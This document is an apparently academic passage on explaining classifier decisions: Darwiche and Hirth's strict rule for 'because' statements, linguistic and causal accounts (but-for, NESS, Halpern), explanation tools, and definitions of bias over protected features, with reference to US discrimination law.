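Darwiche and Hirth do not always follow their own rule. Before they define "because", they write that Greg was admitted because he passed the exam and satisfied one of two additional requirements. This sentence appears in both the 2020 paper and the longer version. It states Greg's complete reason, including the "or", but it is not a "because" statement under their definition.

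Darwiche and Ji use "because" both ways in one paper. In one example, a classifier has three features that take three values each, and the complete reason for its decision on one input is x2 ∧ (y2 ∨ z1), where x2 means that feature X has its second value, and so on. They write that the classifier decided as it did because the input has x2 and either y2 or z1. This condition has the same form as Greg's. But they also discuss an admitted applicant, Luna, and say that if she did not come from a rich hometown, the classifier would reject her *because* of that and because she has applied before (their italics). They justify the word by saying that these two facts together would be the only sufficient reason for the rejection.

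No theorem in these papers depends on the looser sentences, but they show that people who work with the strict rule find it natural to put a complete reason after "because".

The rule also separates "reason" from "because", which ordinary speakers treat as a pair. Darwiche and Hirth call a sufficient reason "a reason" and the complete reason "the reason". Greg's admission therefore has two sufficient reasons and a complete reason, but the rule allows no "because" statement about it. In *On the Nature of Reasons*, Dean McHugh (2024) argues that in English, R is a reason why P just in case "P because R" is true. (He adds that speakers sometimes also require the relevant person to believe it.) Part of his evidence is that "the reason I went is that I wanted to see the monastery" and "the reason I went is because I wanted to see the monastery" mean the same. "Plan" and "idea" don't work this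 way, since "the plan is because we should go climbing" makes no sense. If McHugh is right, it is inconsistent in ordinary English to call {E, ¬F} a reason why C1 admitted Greg and then deny that C1 admitted him because he passed the exam and had applied before.

### What "because" requires in ordinary English

An example about a party lets us compare the strict rule with ordinary usage directly. In McHugh (2024), *The analysis of sufficiency*, someone decides to skip a party after hearing that Sami and Jan are both going. In one version of the story, Sami and Jan are good company separately but always fight when they are together. In the other, each of them is miserable company, and either one is enough to make the party dull. McHugh judges two sentences against each version:

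- In the first, the speaker gives two reasons for staying away: "because Sami is going and because Jan is going".
- In the second, the speaker gives a single reason: "because Sami and Jan are going".

If the two guests are a problem only together, McHugh finds the first sentence, with separate "because" clauses, odd and the second, with a joint clause, fine. The strict rule gives the same results, since a classifier that answers "skip" only when both are going has one sufficient reason, which contains both guests. If each guest is a problem alone, McHugh finds both sentences fine, but the strict rule allows neither the separate clauses nor the joint one, because the decision now has two sufficient reasons with one guest in each. These are one linguist's intuitions, not survey results, but most English speakers would probably share at least his acceptance of the first sentence.

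McHugh argues that "because" requires *sufficiency*, meaning that what follows the word must be enough for the outcome. Suppose that Alice was born in Ireland and has an Irish passport. "She got an Irish passport because she was born in Ireland" is fine, but "because she was born in Europe" is not, since most people born in Europe do not get one. Both facts were necessary, since she would not have got the passport this way if either had been false, so a test of necessity alone could not distinguish the two sentences. "Greg got in because he passed the exam" has the same weakness as the sentence about Europe, since passing the exam was not enough to get him in.

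But the sufficiency that English requires is weaker than a guarantee over every possible input. McHugh points out that one can say "my laptop turned on because I pushed the power button" even though the button does nothing when the battery is empty. Speakers take the charged battery for granted. Similarly, a friend who knows about Greg's work experience and has been waiting for his exam result could naturally say that he got in because he passed. The same sentence could mislead a stranger who knows nothing about his application. The strict rule doesn't distinguish these two cases, because it requires a reason to be sufficient whatever else is true of the applicant.

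The second requirement is *difference-making*. In an example McHugh takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train reaches the station as it would have anyway. It is wrong to say the train reached the station because she flipped the switch. McHugh therefore proposes that "E because C" is true if C is sufficient to produce E and the absence of C is not.

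C can pass this test even if E would have happened without it. If Sami had stayed at home, the speaker would still have skipped the party on account of Jan. But Sami's staying at home would not have *produced* that decision, so "because Sami is going" passes. "Produce" refers to a chain of events leading from C to E, and a classifier's formula contains no such chain, so McHugh's full analysis does not directly apply to C1. It does show that a fact can make the kind of difference "because" requires in English without being necessary for the outcome. Darwiche and Hirth's rule is stricter, since it requires every characteristic named after "because" to be necessary.

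McHugh (2023), *Exhaustification in the semantics of cause and because*, builds something like the word "only" into the meaning of "because", but not in a way that rules out other reasons. The analysis uses exhaustification, an operation that strengthens a statement by denying its alternatives. Here it denies that the absence of C would have been sufficient, but not that some other fact was. The party sentence also counts against the idea that "because" implies "the only reason". If each "because" ruled out every other reason, "because Sami is going and because Jan is going" would contradict itself.

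A listener can still form a false belief. If the speaker mentions only Sami, the host may reasonably conclude that she would come if Sami stayed away. She can cancel this conclusion, without taking back what she said, by adding that Jan's presence would have been enough. The host infers the conclusion from her silence about Jan, and her statement can be true even if the conclusion is false.

The distinction between a false sentence and a misleading true one also matters for sentences that name too much. McHugh's *Are causes ever too strong?* considers a sentence saying that Alice's flick of a switch and rain in New Zealand together caused a light to turn on. The sentence sounds wrong, but McHugh argues that it is true. Listeners compare it with the shorter sentence that leaves out the rain, and infer that the speaker thinks the shorter one is false. When no shorter alternative comes to mind,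 people accept causes that are more specific than they need to be. For example, a newspaper can report that a woman received a Danish passport because her mother was born in Copenhagen, although a birth anywhere in Denmark would have been enough. The same sentence sounds odd in reply to someone who has just said that he has a Danish passport because his father was born in Denmark, since it then suggests that Copenhagen has some special status.

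McHugh finds further support in how people deny such sentences. Someone who is upset only about a lost ring can say "I'm not upset because you lost my wedding ring and my phone", but must stress "and my phone". Speakers use the same stress in "he didn't eat *some* of the cookies, he ate *all* of them", where "some" is true but suggests "not all". On this view, "C1 admitted Greg because he passed the exam, had applied before and has work experience" is true but suggests something false, whereas under the strict rule the sentence itself is false.

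In that paper, McHugh objects to a condition in Joseph Halpern's definition of causes, that a cause may not contain inessential parts. Suppose a proposal passes only if both the chairperson and the CEO vote for it, and both do. Changing either vote would have changed the result, so on Halpern's definition each vote is a cause by itself and the two together are not a cause. McHugh replies that "the proposal passed because the chairperson and the CEO voted yes" is perfectly acceptable. Darwiche and Hirth's rule also excludes inessential parts, but this objection does not affect it, because the rule removes a characteristic only if the rest still guarantee the decision. Neither vote alone guarantees that the proposal passes. The two votes together are the only sufficient reason, so the sentence is true in the strict sense.

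### The strict rule as a convention

The strict rule is therefore wrong as an account of what "because" means in English, but it is easier to defend as a convention for reporting decisions. A reader who knows that the writer follows it can conclude from "C1 admitted Susan because she passed the exam and has high grades" that these two facts were enough and that she needed both. If writers could put any sufficient reason after "because", the reader could conclude only that the two facts were enough. The same kind of sentence would then cover both Susan, who needed her high grades, and Greg, who did not need his earlier application.

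The convention is also safe for readers who have never heard of it. When a strict "because" statement is true, the named property was enough for the decision and each part of it made a difference, as ordinary readers expect. The rule can make a writer leave out a statement they would have accepted, but it does not lead her to mislead them about what was enough or what was needed.

However, the strict rule can make her withhold a good explanation. It is natural to say that the thesis passed because at least two of the three examiners voted yes. This is exactly the complete reason, and it misleads nobody. The strict rule excludes it only because "at least two" is not a list of individual votes. A looser rule would allow "because" before any complete reason, as Darwiche and Hirth do in their sentence about Greg. Every decision would then have a "because" statement, and readers could still work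 out what mattered. From "he passed the exam and had either applied before or had work experience", they can tell that he needed the exam and that losing just one of the other two facts would have made no difference.

The looser rule has two practical drawbacks. First, the full condition can be long, because few complete reasons shorten as neatly as "at least two". For the Republican with 30 sufficient reasons in Shih and colleagues' example, it could be very hard to read. Second, English speakers often use "or" when they don't know which alternative is true, so "He had applied before or had work experience" can sound as if the writer had not checked. Similarly, Darwiche and Hirth's "one of two additional requirements" can sound as if Greg met only one of them, when he met both.

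The strict and looser rules both forbid the most harmful mistake, which is to give one of several sufficient reasons as if it were the whole explanation. They differ only over whether a writer who states the whole condition may introduce it with "because". The looser rule allows this, which is closer to ordinary English and just as accurate if the writer does state the whole condition. But a reader who sees "because he passed the exam and had applied before" cannot tell whether the writer left out an "or". This makes the strict rule easier to enforce. An editor who knows that a decision has two sufficient reasons can strike out "because" without judging how readers will interpret the rest of the sentence.

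## Is such a "because" statement a claim about causes?

Darwiche and Hirth say they aim to give insight into what caused a classifier's decision, and they write of properties that "trigger" it. But their definitions use only the classifier's formula and the instance, with no notion of cause. Whether "C1 admitted Susan because she passed the exam and has high grades" is also a causal claim depends on which of several competing tests for causation is used.

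The simplest test for causation is the *but-for test*, which courts also use. A fact is a but-for cause of an outcome if, all else equal, the outcome would not have occurred without it. C1 rejected Jackie, who failed the entrance exam, and would have admitted her if she had passed, so failing the exam is a but-for cause of her rejection. The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought this is roughly what people ordinarily mean by "cause". According to *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, a set of university notes on his 1974 book, he called such a fact "necessary in the circumstances" and immediately acknowledged that overdetermination is a problem for the idea.

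*Overdetermination* means that two or more factors are each enough for the outcome. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, gives the example of Jane and Julie, who each give the same man a lethal dose of poison. If either dose had been missing, the other would still have killed him, so by the but-for test neither of them caused his death, which is absurd. Dyrkolbotn thinks the test is hard to fault when it does identify a cause, but it misses some causes.

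It finds only one for Greg, his exam result, because his earlier application and his work experience each made the other unnecessary.

### A necessary part of something sufficient

Mackie had proposed a different test in 1965. In his example, experts conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not sufficient for the fire, which also needed something flammable nearby. It was not necessary either, since a fire could have started in some other way. But the short circuit and the other conditions were sufficient together, and the other conditions would not have been sufficient without the short circuit. Mackie called such a factor an *INUS condition*: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

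Prime implicants fit this description well. Neither work experience (W) nor E alone guarantees admission by C1, but {E, W} does. {E, W} isn't necessary, because {E, ¬F} and {E, G} also guarantee admission. Work experience is therefore an INUS condition for admission.

Before calling such a condition the cause of a particular event, Mackie also required that the rest of the sufficient condition be present and that no other sufficient condition be present. Greg's case meets the first requirement but not the second, because he had also applied before. The second requirement, which some later summaries of Mackie leave out, is very close to Darwiche and Hirth's rule that there be only one sufficient reason.

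The *NESS test* ("necessary element of a sufficient set") drops that requirement. Richard Wright developed and named it, building on an idea from the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. A fact is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without it. Jane's and Julie's doses both pass, since each was sufficient by itself.

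For a classifier, the actual conditions are the characteristics of the instance, and a set of them is sufficient if it guarantees the decision. The characteristics that pass the NESS test are exactly those that occur in at least one sufficient reason. Every characteristic in a sufficient reason passes, because the reason guarantees the decision and would not do so without it. Conversely, suppose a set S guarantees the decision but would not without the characteristic c. Removing the superfluous characteristics from S leaves a sufficient reason, which must contain c because no subset of S that lacks c guarantees the decision.

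Under the NESS test, Greg's exam result, earlier application and work experience all caused his admission, and his low grades did not. His work experience counts as a cause because it contributed to some sufficient set. No strict "because" statement about his admission is true, however, since the strict rule requires one set to account for the whole decision.

Dyrkolbotn objects that NESS can miss a contribution. Suppose one full dose is lethal, Jane gives half a dose and Julie gives a full one. Jane's half is not a necessary part of any sufficient set, because such a set has to include Julie's dose, which is enough by itself. But if Julie's only alternative had been to give half a dose, Jane's half would have guaranteed the death whichever dose Julie gave, so it would pass the test. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's status should depend on what else Julie could have done. The strict rule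 also depends on Julie's alternatives. If we treat the two doses as inputs, "he died because Julie gave a full dose" is true when she could have given nothing, and false when she had to give at least half.

### Halpern's definition of an actual cause

The order of events creates another difficulty. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Most people would say that only Suzy's throw shattered the bottle. But neither throw counts as a cause under the but-for test, and both count under NESS if "sufficient" means only that the bottle always shatters when someone throws.

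Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, deals with this by describing the steps between the throws and the shattering. A *causal model* consists of variables and equations that specify how each variable depends on others. Here the variables are whether Suzy throws, whether Billy throws, whether each rock hits the bottle, and whether the bottle shatters. Suzy's rock hits if she throws it. Billy's hits if he throws it and Suzy's has not hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. To work out what would have happened if a variable had been different, we replace its equation with the new value and recalculate everything that depends on it.

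In such a model, a set X of variables with their actual values is an *actual cause* of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** The variables in X really had those values, and the outcome really occurred.
- **AC2.** There are other values for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables, such that the outcome does not occur if we give X the new values and hold W at its actual values.
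- **AC3.** No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

If W is empty and X is a single variable, AC2 is the but-for test. AC2 adds the option of holding other variables at their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and suppose that Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because whatever we hold at its actual value, Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle if he doesn't throw. AC3 excludes causes with unnecessary parts. Without it, Halpern notes, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

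In Halpern's definition, a cause can have several members, and he calls each one *part of a cause*. If Jane and Julie each give a man a lethal dose, the two doses together are the actual cause of his death, since both would have to change for him to live. Halpern says that what people call causes are often only parts of causes in this sense. He also says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one, and that the most one can do is show that it is useful.

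### Actual causes are contrastive explanations

We can treat a classifier as a causal model in which each feature gets its value from outside the model, no feature affects another, and the classifier's formula determines the decision.

In this model, holding other features at their actual values makes no difference to AC2, because changing the features in X would not change them anyway. Holding the decision fixed can only stop it from changing. AC2 therefore requires only that some change to the features in X alone would change the decision. AC3 requires X to be a minimal such set. Together these conditions define a contrastive explanation, so the actual causes of a decision are exactly its contrastive explanations. (Strictly, the decision also counts as a cause of itself, which we can ignore.) Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image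 Classification*, prove the same equivalence.

A strict "because" statement is true exactly when every contrastive explanation contains exactly one feature. In this model, an actual cause with one feature is a but-for cause. So if a classifier doesn't always decide the same way and its inputs don't affect each other, a decision has a true "because" statement if and only if every actual cause of it is a but-for cause with one feature.

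The equivalence with contrastive explanations also reconciles Halpern's definition with NESS. A sufficient reason is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, so if we remove a characteristic from it, it misses some contrastive explanation that contains that characteristic. The same argument works with the two kinds of explanation exchanged. A characteristic is therefore part of an actual cause exactly when it occurs in some sufficient reason, that is, when it passes NESS. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already given conditions under which a version of the NESS test agrees with the then-current Halpern-Pearl definition.

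| Characteristic | But-for cause? | Passes NESS? | Halpern's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susan: passed the exam | yes | yes | a cause by itself |
| Susan: high grades | yes | yes | a cause by itself |
| Susan: first application | no | no | not part of a cause |
| Susan: no work experience | no | no | not part of a cause |
| Greg: passed the exam | yes | yes | a cause by itself |
| Greg: applied before | no | yes | part of a cause, with work experience |
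| Greg: work experience | no | yes | part of a cause, with the earlier application |
| Greg: low grades | no | no | not part of a cause |

The but-for test and NESS agree on every characteristic for Susan but disagree on two for Greg. Those two characteristics rule out a "because" statement in his case.

The property in a "because" statement is usually not an actual cause. Susan's exam result and her grades are each a cause, so the two together fail AC3. Her "because" statement means that these are all the causes of the decision and that together they were enough for it. Jackie's statement contains only one characteristic, so the property is also the cause.

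### When one feature affects another

The derivation relied on the assumption that changing one feature leaves the others unchanged. Anybody can type a different income into an application form and leave the savings alone, but when a person's actual income changes, other features such as their savings often change too.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with a high income or large savings. Nora has both, so there are two sufficient reasons, and no strict "because" statement is true. But suppose also that all her savings come out of her income, and that on a low income she would have none. The lender would then have refused her if her income had been low, so her income is a but-for cause of the approval. Her savings are not part of any cause. If she had spent them, her income would still have been enough, and income and savings together fail AC3 because income alone is already a cause. The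 only actual cause is therefore a single but-for cause, yet no strict "because" statement is true, so the equivalence fails.

*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) gives an abstract example with the same structure, in which one variable copies another and the outcome occurs if either is true. The copy is sufficient for the outcome, but it is not part of any actual cause.

A "because" statement can also leave out a cause. If the lender looks only at savings, then in the strict sense it approves Nora because she has large savings. But her income caused those savings, so it was also a but-for cause of the approval.

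A "because" statement can still be a claim about causes when features are merely correlated. If studying hard tends to produce both high grades and a pass in the exam, changing an applicant's grades would not change her exam result. The problem arises when one feature affects another. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) warns that for tabular data, the kind that lenders use, treating features as independent is only an approximation and may give inaccurate results.

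"The lender would have approved her even with a low income" is therefore true if it means that the lender would have approved a form with a low income and the same savings, but false if it means that Nora could have taken a lower-paid job and still got the loan. The strict rule supports only the first reading. Someone auditing the lender's rule needs that reading, but Nora probably needs the second.

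### Same decisions, different steps

A classifier's formula also leaves out how the classifier reaches its decision. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) describe an "Old Boys' Club Bank" that rejects every applicant who is not a man, checks the credit of the men, and lends to those whose credit is good. The bank refuses another Alice, a woman with bad credit.

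The bank's formula for approval is "male and good credit", so Alice's gender and her credit are each a sufficient reason for her refusal, and no strict "because" statement holds. Neither is a but-for cause, since the bank would still have refused her if only her gender or only her credit had been different. If we treat the bank as a model with two inputs and one output, the two facts are jointly the cause under Halpern's definition. But the bank never looked at her credit, and it seems clear that it refused her because she is a woman.

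Halpern's definition gives this answer too if the model includes the credit check. Alice did not fail a credit check, because the bank never ran one. If we hold that fixed and change her gender, the bank lends to her, so her gender is a cause by itself. Changing her credit does not change the decision, whatever we hold fixed. Urbaniak and colleagues point out that simply following the steps leads to the same conclusion, since Alice's credit had no influence on anything that happened. This argument does not require imagining a man with bad credit who has not failed the check, which one may find odd.

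Suppose a second bank checks credit first, rejects applicants with bad credit, and asks about gender only afterwards. It makes the same decision on every possible applicant, so it has the same formula and the same sufficient reasons. But it refuses Alice on account of her credit. No rule that uses only the formula can distinguish the two banks. Darwiche and Hirth's rule allows no "because" statement about Alice's refusal at either bank, which is the safe choice. For a man with bad credit, the rule gives credit as the reason at both banks, and the steps each bank follows support that answer.

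A "because" statement also does not explain why the classifier has its formula. If the university trained C1 on its past admissions, those admissions and whoever chose the four features helped cause Susan's admission, but none of this appears in her instance. The strict statement is a causal claim only in the narrow sense that it describes what would happen to the output if somebody changed the inputs directly. It does not describe the applicant's life, the training of the model or the computation inside it.

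### Causal explanations of classifiers

Several researchers have used Halpern's theory to define explanations for classifiers, and their definitions come close to sufficient reasons. Chockler and Halpern define an explanation relative to a set of inputs considered possible. It is a smallest property that guarantees the decision on all of those inputs. At least one of the inputs must have the property and get the decision. Finally, whenever the property and the decision occur together, some characteristic in the property must be part of an actual cause of the decision. They prove that if an input's characteristics do not affect each other and every input is considered possible, this last requirement follows from the others, so an explanation of a decision is a sufficient reason.

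Because of this, one decision can have several explanations. In Chockler and Halpern's example, three voters can each vote for a candidate or abstain, and one vote is enough to win. Any one of the votes cast explains the victory. Chockler and Halpern criticize an earlier definition by Mothilal and colleagues (2021), which required part of the explanation to be an actual cause by itself. If all three vote, the only actual cause is the three votes together, so only all three count as an explanation under that definition. Chockler and Halpern find this unintuitive. They add that the ears and nose may be one explanation for a picture of a cat, and the tail and hind paws another. Their "explanation" is a weaker notion than Darwiche and Hirth's "because", which allows no statement in either case if there are several sufficient reasons.

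Restricting the set of possible inputs brings the theory closer to ordinary speech. When the friend who knows about Greg's work experience says that he got in because he passed the exam, the friend is considering only applicants with work experience. Of those applicants, C1 admits exactly the ones who passed, so {E} is the only sufficient reason. The statement is therefore true in the strict sense, given what the friend takes for granted.

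Chockler and Halpern also allow *partial explanations*, which guarantee the decision only with high probability. These need care when one answer is much more common than the other. For example, nearly all brain scans from a general population show no tumor, so "no tumor" is very probable given almost any single pixel, and that pixel may count as a good explanation of the decision. Chockler and Halpern propose using probabilities from patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumor, and requiring near-certainty.

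Kelly and Chockler apply these ideas to images by masking pixels. In their terms, a *sufficient explanation* is a smallest set of pixels that gets the original label when everything else is masked. A *necessary explanation* is a smallest set whose masking changes the label, and a *complete explanation* is a smallest set that does both. "Complete" has a different meaning here than in "complete reason", and a complete explanation doesn't justify a "because" statement. For example, if masking a characteristic means switching it to its opposite, {E} is a complete explanation of Greg's admission. Masking everything else gives him Susan's characteristics, and C1 admits her, while masking E gets him rejected. But C1 did not admit him "because" he passed the exam, since passing does not guarantee admission.

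Their sufficient explanations are weaker than sufficient reasons because they need to produce the label against only one masked background. In one photo of a ladybug, a small set of pixels is enough for the label "ladybug", but revealing a few more pixels changes the label to a young newt. Across three models and three sets of images, the sufficient explanations their program found covered about 4% of the image on average. Sets that were also necessary for the label and reproduced the model's original confidence had to cover about 53%. The 4% figure is little evidence of how many pixels would guarantee the label whatever the rest of the image contained.

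Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues turned actual causality into a test for popular explanation tools, most of which give each feature a score. They defined the correct score as the *degree of responsibility*, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other features that must change along with this one to change the output. A feature that is not part of any cause gets 0. Greg's exam result scores 1, his earlier application and work experience score 1/2 each, and his grades score 0. Susan's exam result and grades each score 1, and her other characteristics score 0. A feature scores 1 exactly when it is a but-for cause, so a decision has a true "because" statement exactly when every score is 0 or 1 and at least one is 1.

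They generated random formulas with 3 to 10 variables and measured how far each tool's scores were from the correct ones, with 0 meaning a perfect match. For 10-variable formulas that could include "not" and "exclusive or", the distances were:

| Tool | Distance from the correct scores |
|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.072 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.105 |
| DeepLift | 0.109 |
| Saliency | 0.122 |
| Shapley values | 0.269 |
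| KernelShap | 0.303 |
| InputXGrad | 0.342 |

The researchers who ran the comparison designed B-ReX themselves to estimate responsibility, so its lead is unsurprising. The more useful result is that widely used scores such as Shapley values measure something rather different from causal responsibility.

Even a perfect result on this test would not settle whether a "because" statement is true. The test uses Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares scores as shares of a total. In the earlier example, three examiners all vote to pass a thesis. If the thesis needs three votes, each vote has responsibility 1 and the "because" statement naming all three is true. If it needs two, each vote has responsibility 1/2 and no such statement is true. Each examiner's share is one third in both cases, so the divergence between them is zero.

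Urbaniak and colleagues also give scores, but theirs can take account of the steps inside a decision. A candidate cause's *probabilistic causal impact* depends on whether the outcome persists when the cause keeps its actual value and whether it changes when the cause takes another value. They average the results over many choices of which other variables to hold at their actual values, whereas Halpern's definition requires only that at least one choice works. They prove that, under certain conditions, a candidate's score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause.

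In a version of the Old Boys' Club Bank that involves chance, the bank checks the credit of 20% of women and 90% of men. The method gives Alice's gender a score of 0.263 and her credit 0.199. Her credit still gets a positive score because the bank might have checked it. If the method never holds the result of the credit check fixed, her gender scores 0.210 and her credit 0.240, which reverses the order. Shapley values also rank her credit first.

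Averaging also lets the method handle larger models. With an hour of computing time, an exact search for actual causes failed at 17 variables, while the averaging method still identified causes correctly 85% of the time at 89 variables. But the method needs a full causal model, including the steps between input and output and the effects of one feature on another. Someone who has only the classifier's formula can check a strict "because" statement but cannot calculate this score for Alice, because the formula does not show whether the bank ever looked at her credit.

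## Can a decision be biased without being made "because" of a protected feature?

The Old Boys' Club Bank lends only to men with good credit. When it refuses Alice, a woman with bad credit, we can't make a strict "because" statement about the decision, but nobody would conclude that the bank treats women fairly. Whether a decision depends on something it should ignore is a separate question, which Darwiche and Hirth answer with definitions that do not use the word "because".

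A *protected feature* is one that a decision is not supposed to depend on, such as gender or ethnicity. A decision is *biased* if changing only protected features can reverse it. A classifier is *biased* if it makes at least one biased decision. "Bias" here means only dependence on protected features. It can help an applicant as well as harm her, and it does not imply that anyone is prejudiced. People, rather than logic, determine which features to protect, and they may do so after the classifier is already in use.

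Darwiche and Hirth illustrate the definitions with another admissions classifier:

C3 = (G ∧ E) ∨ (G ∧ M) ∨ (G ∧ R)

As before, G means high grades and E means a pass in the entrance exam. M means that the applicant is male and R that he or she comes from a rich hometown, and both of these features are protected. C3 admits applicants with high grades if they also passed the exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Four possible applicants have high grades but failed the exam:

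| Applicant | Instance | Decision | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | {G, ¬E, M, R} | admitted | {G, M}, {G, R} |
| Scott | {G, ¬E, M, ¬R} | admitted | {G, M} |
| Heather | {G, ¬E, ¬M, R} | admitted | {G, R} |
| Nancy | {G, ¬E, ¬M, ¬R} | rejected | {¬E, ¬M, ¬R} |

The four applicants with high grades who failed the exam differ only in protected features, and C3 rejects one of them, so all four decisions are biased. The other twelve decisions are not biased, because C3 admits everyone with high grades who passed the exam and rejects everyone with low grades, whatever their sex or hometown.

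Bob's decision is biased, but no strict "because" statement about it is true, since it has two sufficient reasons. If Bob were a woman, he would have Heather's characteristics and still get in. If he came from a poorer town, he would have Scott's and still get in. Only changing both turns him into Nancy. (Darwiche and Hirth introduce Nancy as similar to Bob except for her hometown, but the difference in sex is essential to the example.)

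The decision to admit Scott is also biased, and in his case we can say that C3 admitted him because he has high grades and is male.

### Recognizing bias from the sufficient reasons

Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is biased exactly when every one of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature.

Suppose first that some sufficient reason contains no protected feature. It stays true however we change the protected features, so the decision stays the same and is not biased. Now suppose that the decision is not biased. Any input that shares all of the instance's unprotected characteristics can differ from it only in protected features, so it gets the same decision. Those characteristics therefore guarantee the decision, and removing any superfluous ones leaves a sufficient reason that contains no protected feature.

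The sufficient reasons need not all contain the same protected feature. One of Bob's contains his sex and the other his hometown. A decision is biased exactly when at least one of its contrastive explanations consists entirely of protected features. Bob's contrastive explanations are {G} and {M, R}, and the second explains both why the decision is biased and why it allows no "because" statement.

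If there is only one protected feature, every sufficient reason for a biased decision includes it, so changing that feature alone reverses the decision. Even then, the decision may not have been made "because" of any single property. Suppose a college admits men who have high grades or passed the exam, and nobody else. A man with both has two sufficient reasons for admission, {male, high grades} and {male, passed the exam}. He would have been rejected if he were a woman, but no single property was the reason he was admitted.

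A quick way to test a decision for bias is to replace every unprotected characteristic in its complete reason with "true" and check whether the result can still be false. Bob's complete reason, G ∧ (M ∨ R), becomes M ∨ R. This is false for a woman from a poorer town, so the decision is biased.

Working from a list of sufficient reasons is riskier, because the list may be incomplete. For the earlier formula (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z) and the input X, Y, Z, the sufficient reasons are {X, Z} and {X, Y}. Darwiche and Hirth point out that some algorithms generate only enough prime implicants to express the formula, and these can miss {X, Y}. If Z is protected, an auditor who saw only {X, Z} would report that the decision is biased, even though changing Z would not change the decision. An incomplete list can still prove that a decision is unbiased if it includes a sufficient reason without a protected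 feature.

### An unbiased decision by a biased classifier

Lisa has high grades (G), passed the exam (E), is not male (¬M) and comes from a rich hometown (R). C3 admits her for two sufficient reasons, {G, E} and {G, R}. The decision is unbiased because the first reason contains no protected feature. But the second contains R, which is protected, and this shows that C3 makes biased decisions about other people.

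This follows from a second theorem: a classifier is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature. A biased classifier makes at least one biased decision, and every sufficient reason for that decision contains a protected feature. Conversely, suppose a sufficient reason τ contains protected features. If we remove them, the remaining characteristics no longer guarantee the decision, because nothing in τ was superfluous. So some input γ has all the remaining characteristics but gets the other decision. Giving γ the protected characteristics we removed produces an input that has all of τ and therefore gets the original decision. The two inputs differ only in protected features, so the classifier's decisions on both are biased.

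We can use the proof to find people whom the bias affects. Removing R from Lisa's reason {G, R} leaves {G}. Nancy is the only applicant with high grades whom C3 rejects, and she differs from Heather, whom C3 admits, only in not having a rich hometown.

If a college told Lisa only about {G, E}, it would give her a correct sufficient reason that proves her own admission was unbiased. But she would learn nothing about how C3 treats Nancy.

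Alice's refusal by the Old Boys' Club Bank is also unbiased under Darwiche and Hirth's definition, because her bad credit is a sufficient reason that contains no protected feature. This is hard to accept, since the bank never looked at her credit, but the definition, like the strict rule for "because", uses only the formula. The theorem about classifiers still correctly implies that the bank itself is biased, because Alice's gender is another sufficient reason.

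### What a "because" statement proves about bias

If a decision was made "because" of a property that includes a protected feature, its only sufficient reason contains that feature, so the decision is biased. Changing the protected feature alone would also have reversed the decision, a stronger condition than the definition of bias requires.

The lack of a true "because" statement does not by itself show whether a decision is biased. Neither Bob's decision nor Lisa's allows any such statement, but only Bob's is biased. An auditor who looked for bias by collecting true "because" statements that mention sex or hometown would find Scott, Heather and Nancy but miss Bob.

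If a true "because" statement names only unprotected features, however, the decision is unbiased, since its only sufficient reason contains no protected feature. The classifier can still be biased. For example, C3 is biased, but it admits a woman from a poorer town because she has high grades and passed the exam. No sufficient reason for her admission contains a protected feature, so nobody could discover C3's bias from her case.

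### "Because of" in US discrimination law

The main US statute on job discrimination, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, forbids employers from firing, refusing to hire or otherwise discriminating against someone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". The age discrimination statute of 1967 also uses "because of". Courts have had to decide what that phrase requires, and their answer differs from Darwiche and Hirth's.

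Jack Gross, the plaintiff in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services, Inc.* (2009), was 54 when his employer reassigned him and gave many of his duties to a woman in her early forties. He sued under the federal age discrimination law. The trial judge told the jury to find for him if age was a "motivating factor", meaning that it played a part in the decision, unless the employer proved that it would have done the same regardless of his age. The jury awarded him $46,945, but an appeals court ordered a new trial under different instructions. The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the appeals court's ruling and held that a judge should never give a "motivating factor" instruction in an age case. Citing dictionaries, it reasoned that "because of" means "by reason of", so age must be the reason that the employer decided to act. Age need not be the only reason under this standard, but the employee must prove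 that it was a but-for cause.

Eleven years later, the Court explained how little the but-for test requires in *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), a case about employees who said their employers had fired them for being gay or transgender. The opinion describes the test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes", and notes that events often have several but-for causes. If a car accident happened both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal a turn, each failure is a but-for cause. An employer therefore cannot escape liability by pointing to another factor that contributed. The Court noted that Congress could have written "solely" or "primarily because of" but did not.

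With two-valued features, the characteristics that pass the but-for test are the necessary ones. Scott's sex is a but-for cause of his admission, although "C3 admitted Scott because he is male" is false under the strict rule because it doesn't also name his grades. Sex is also a but-for cause for the man at the college that admits only men who have high grades or passed the exam, although the strict rule allows no "because" statement about him.

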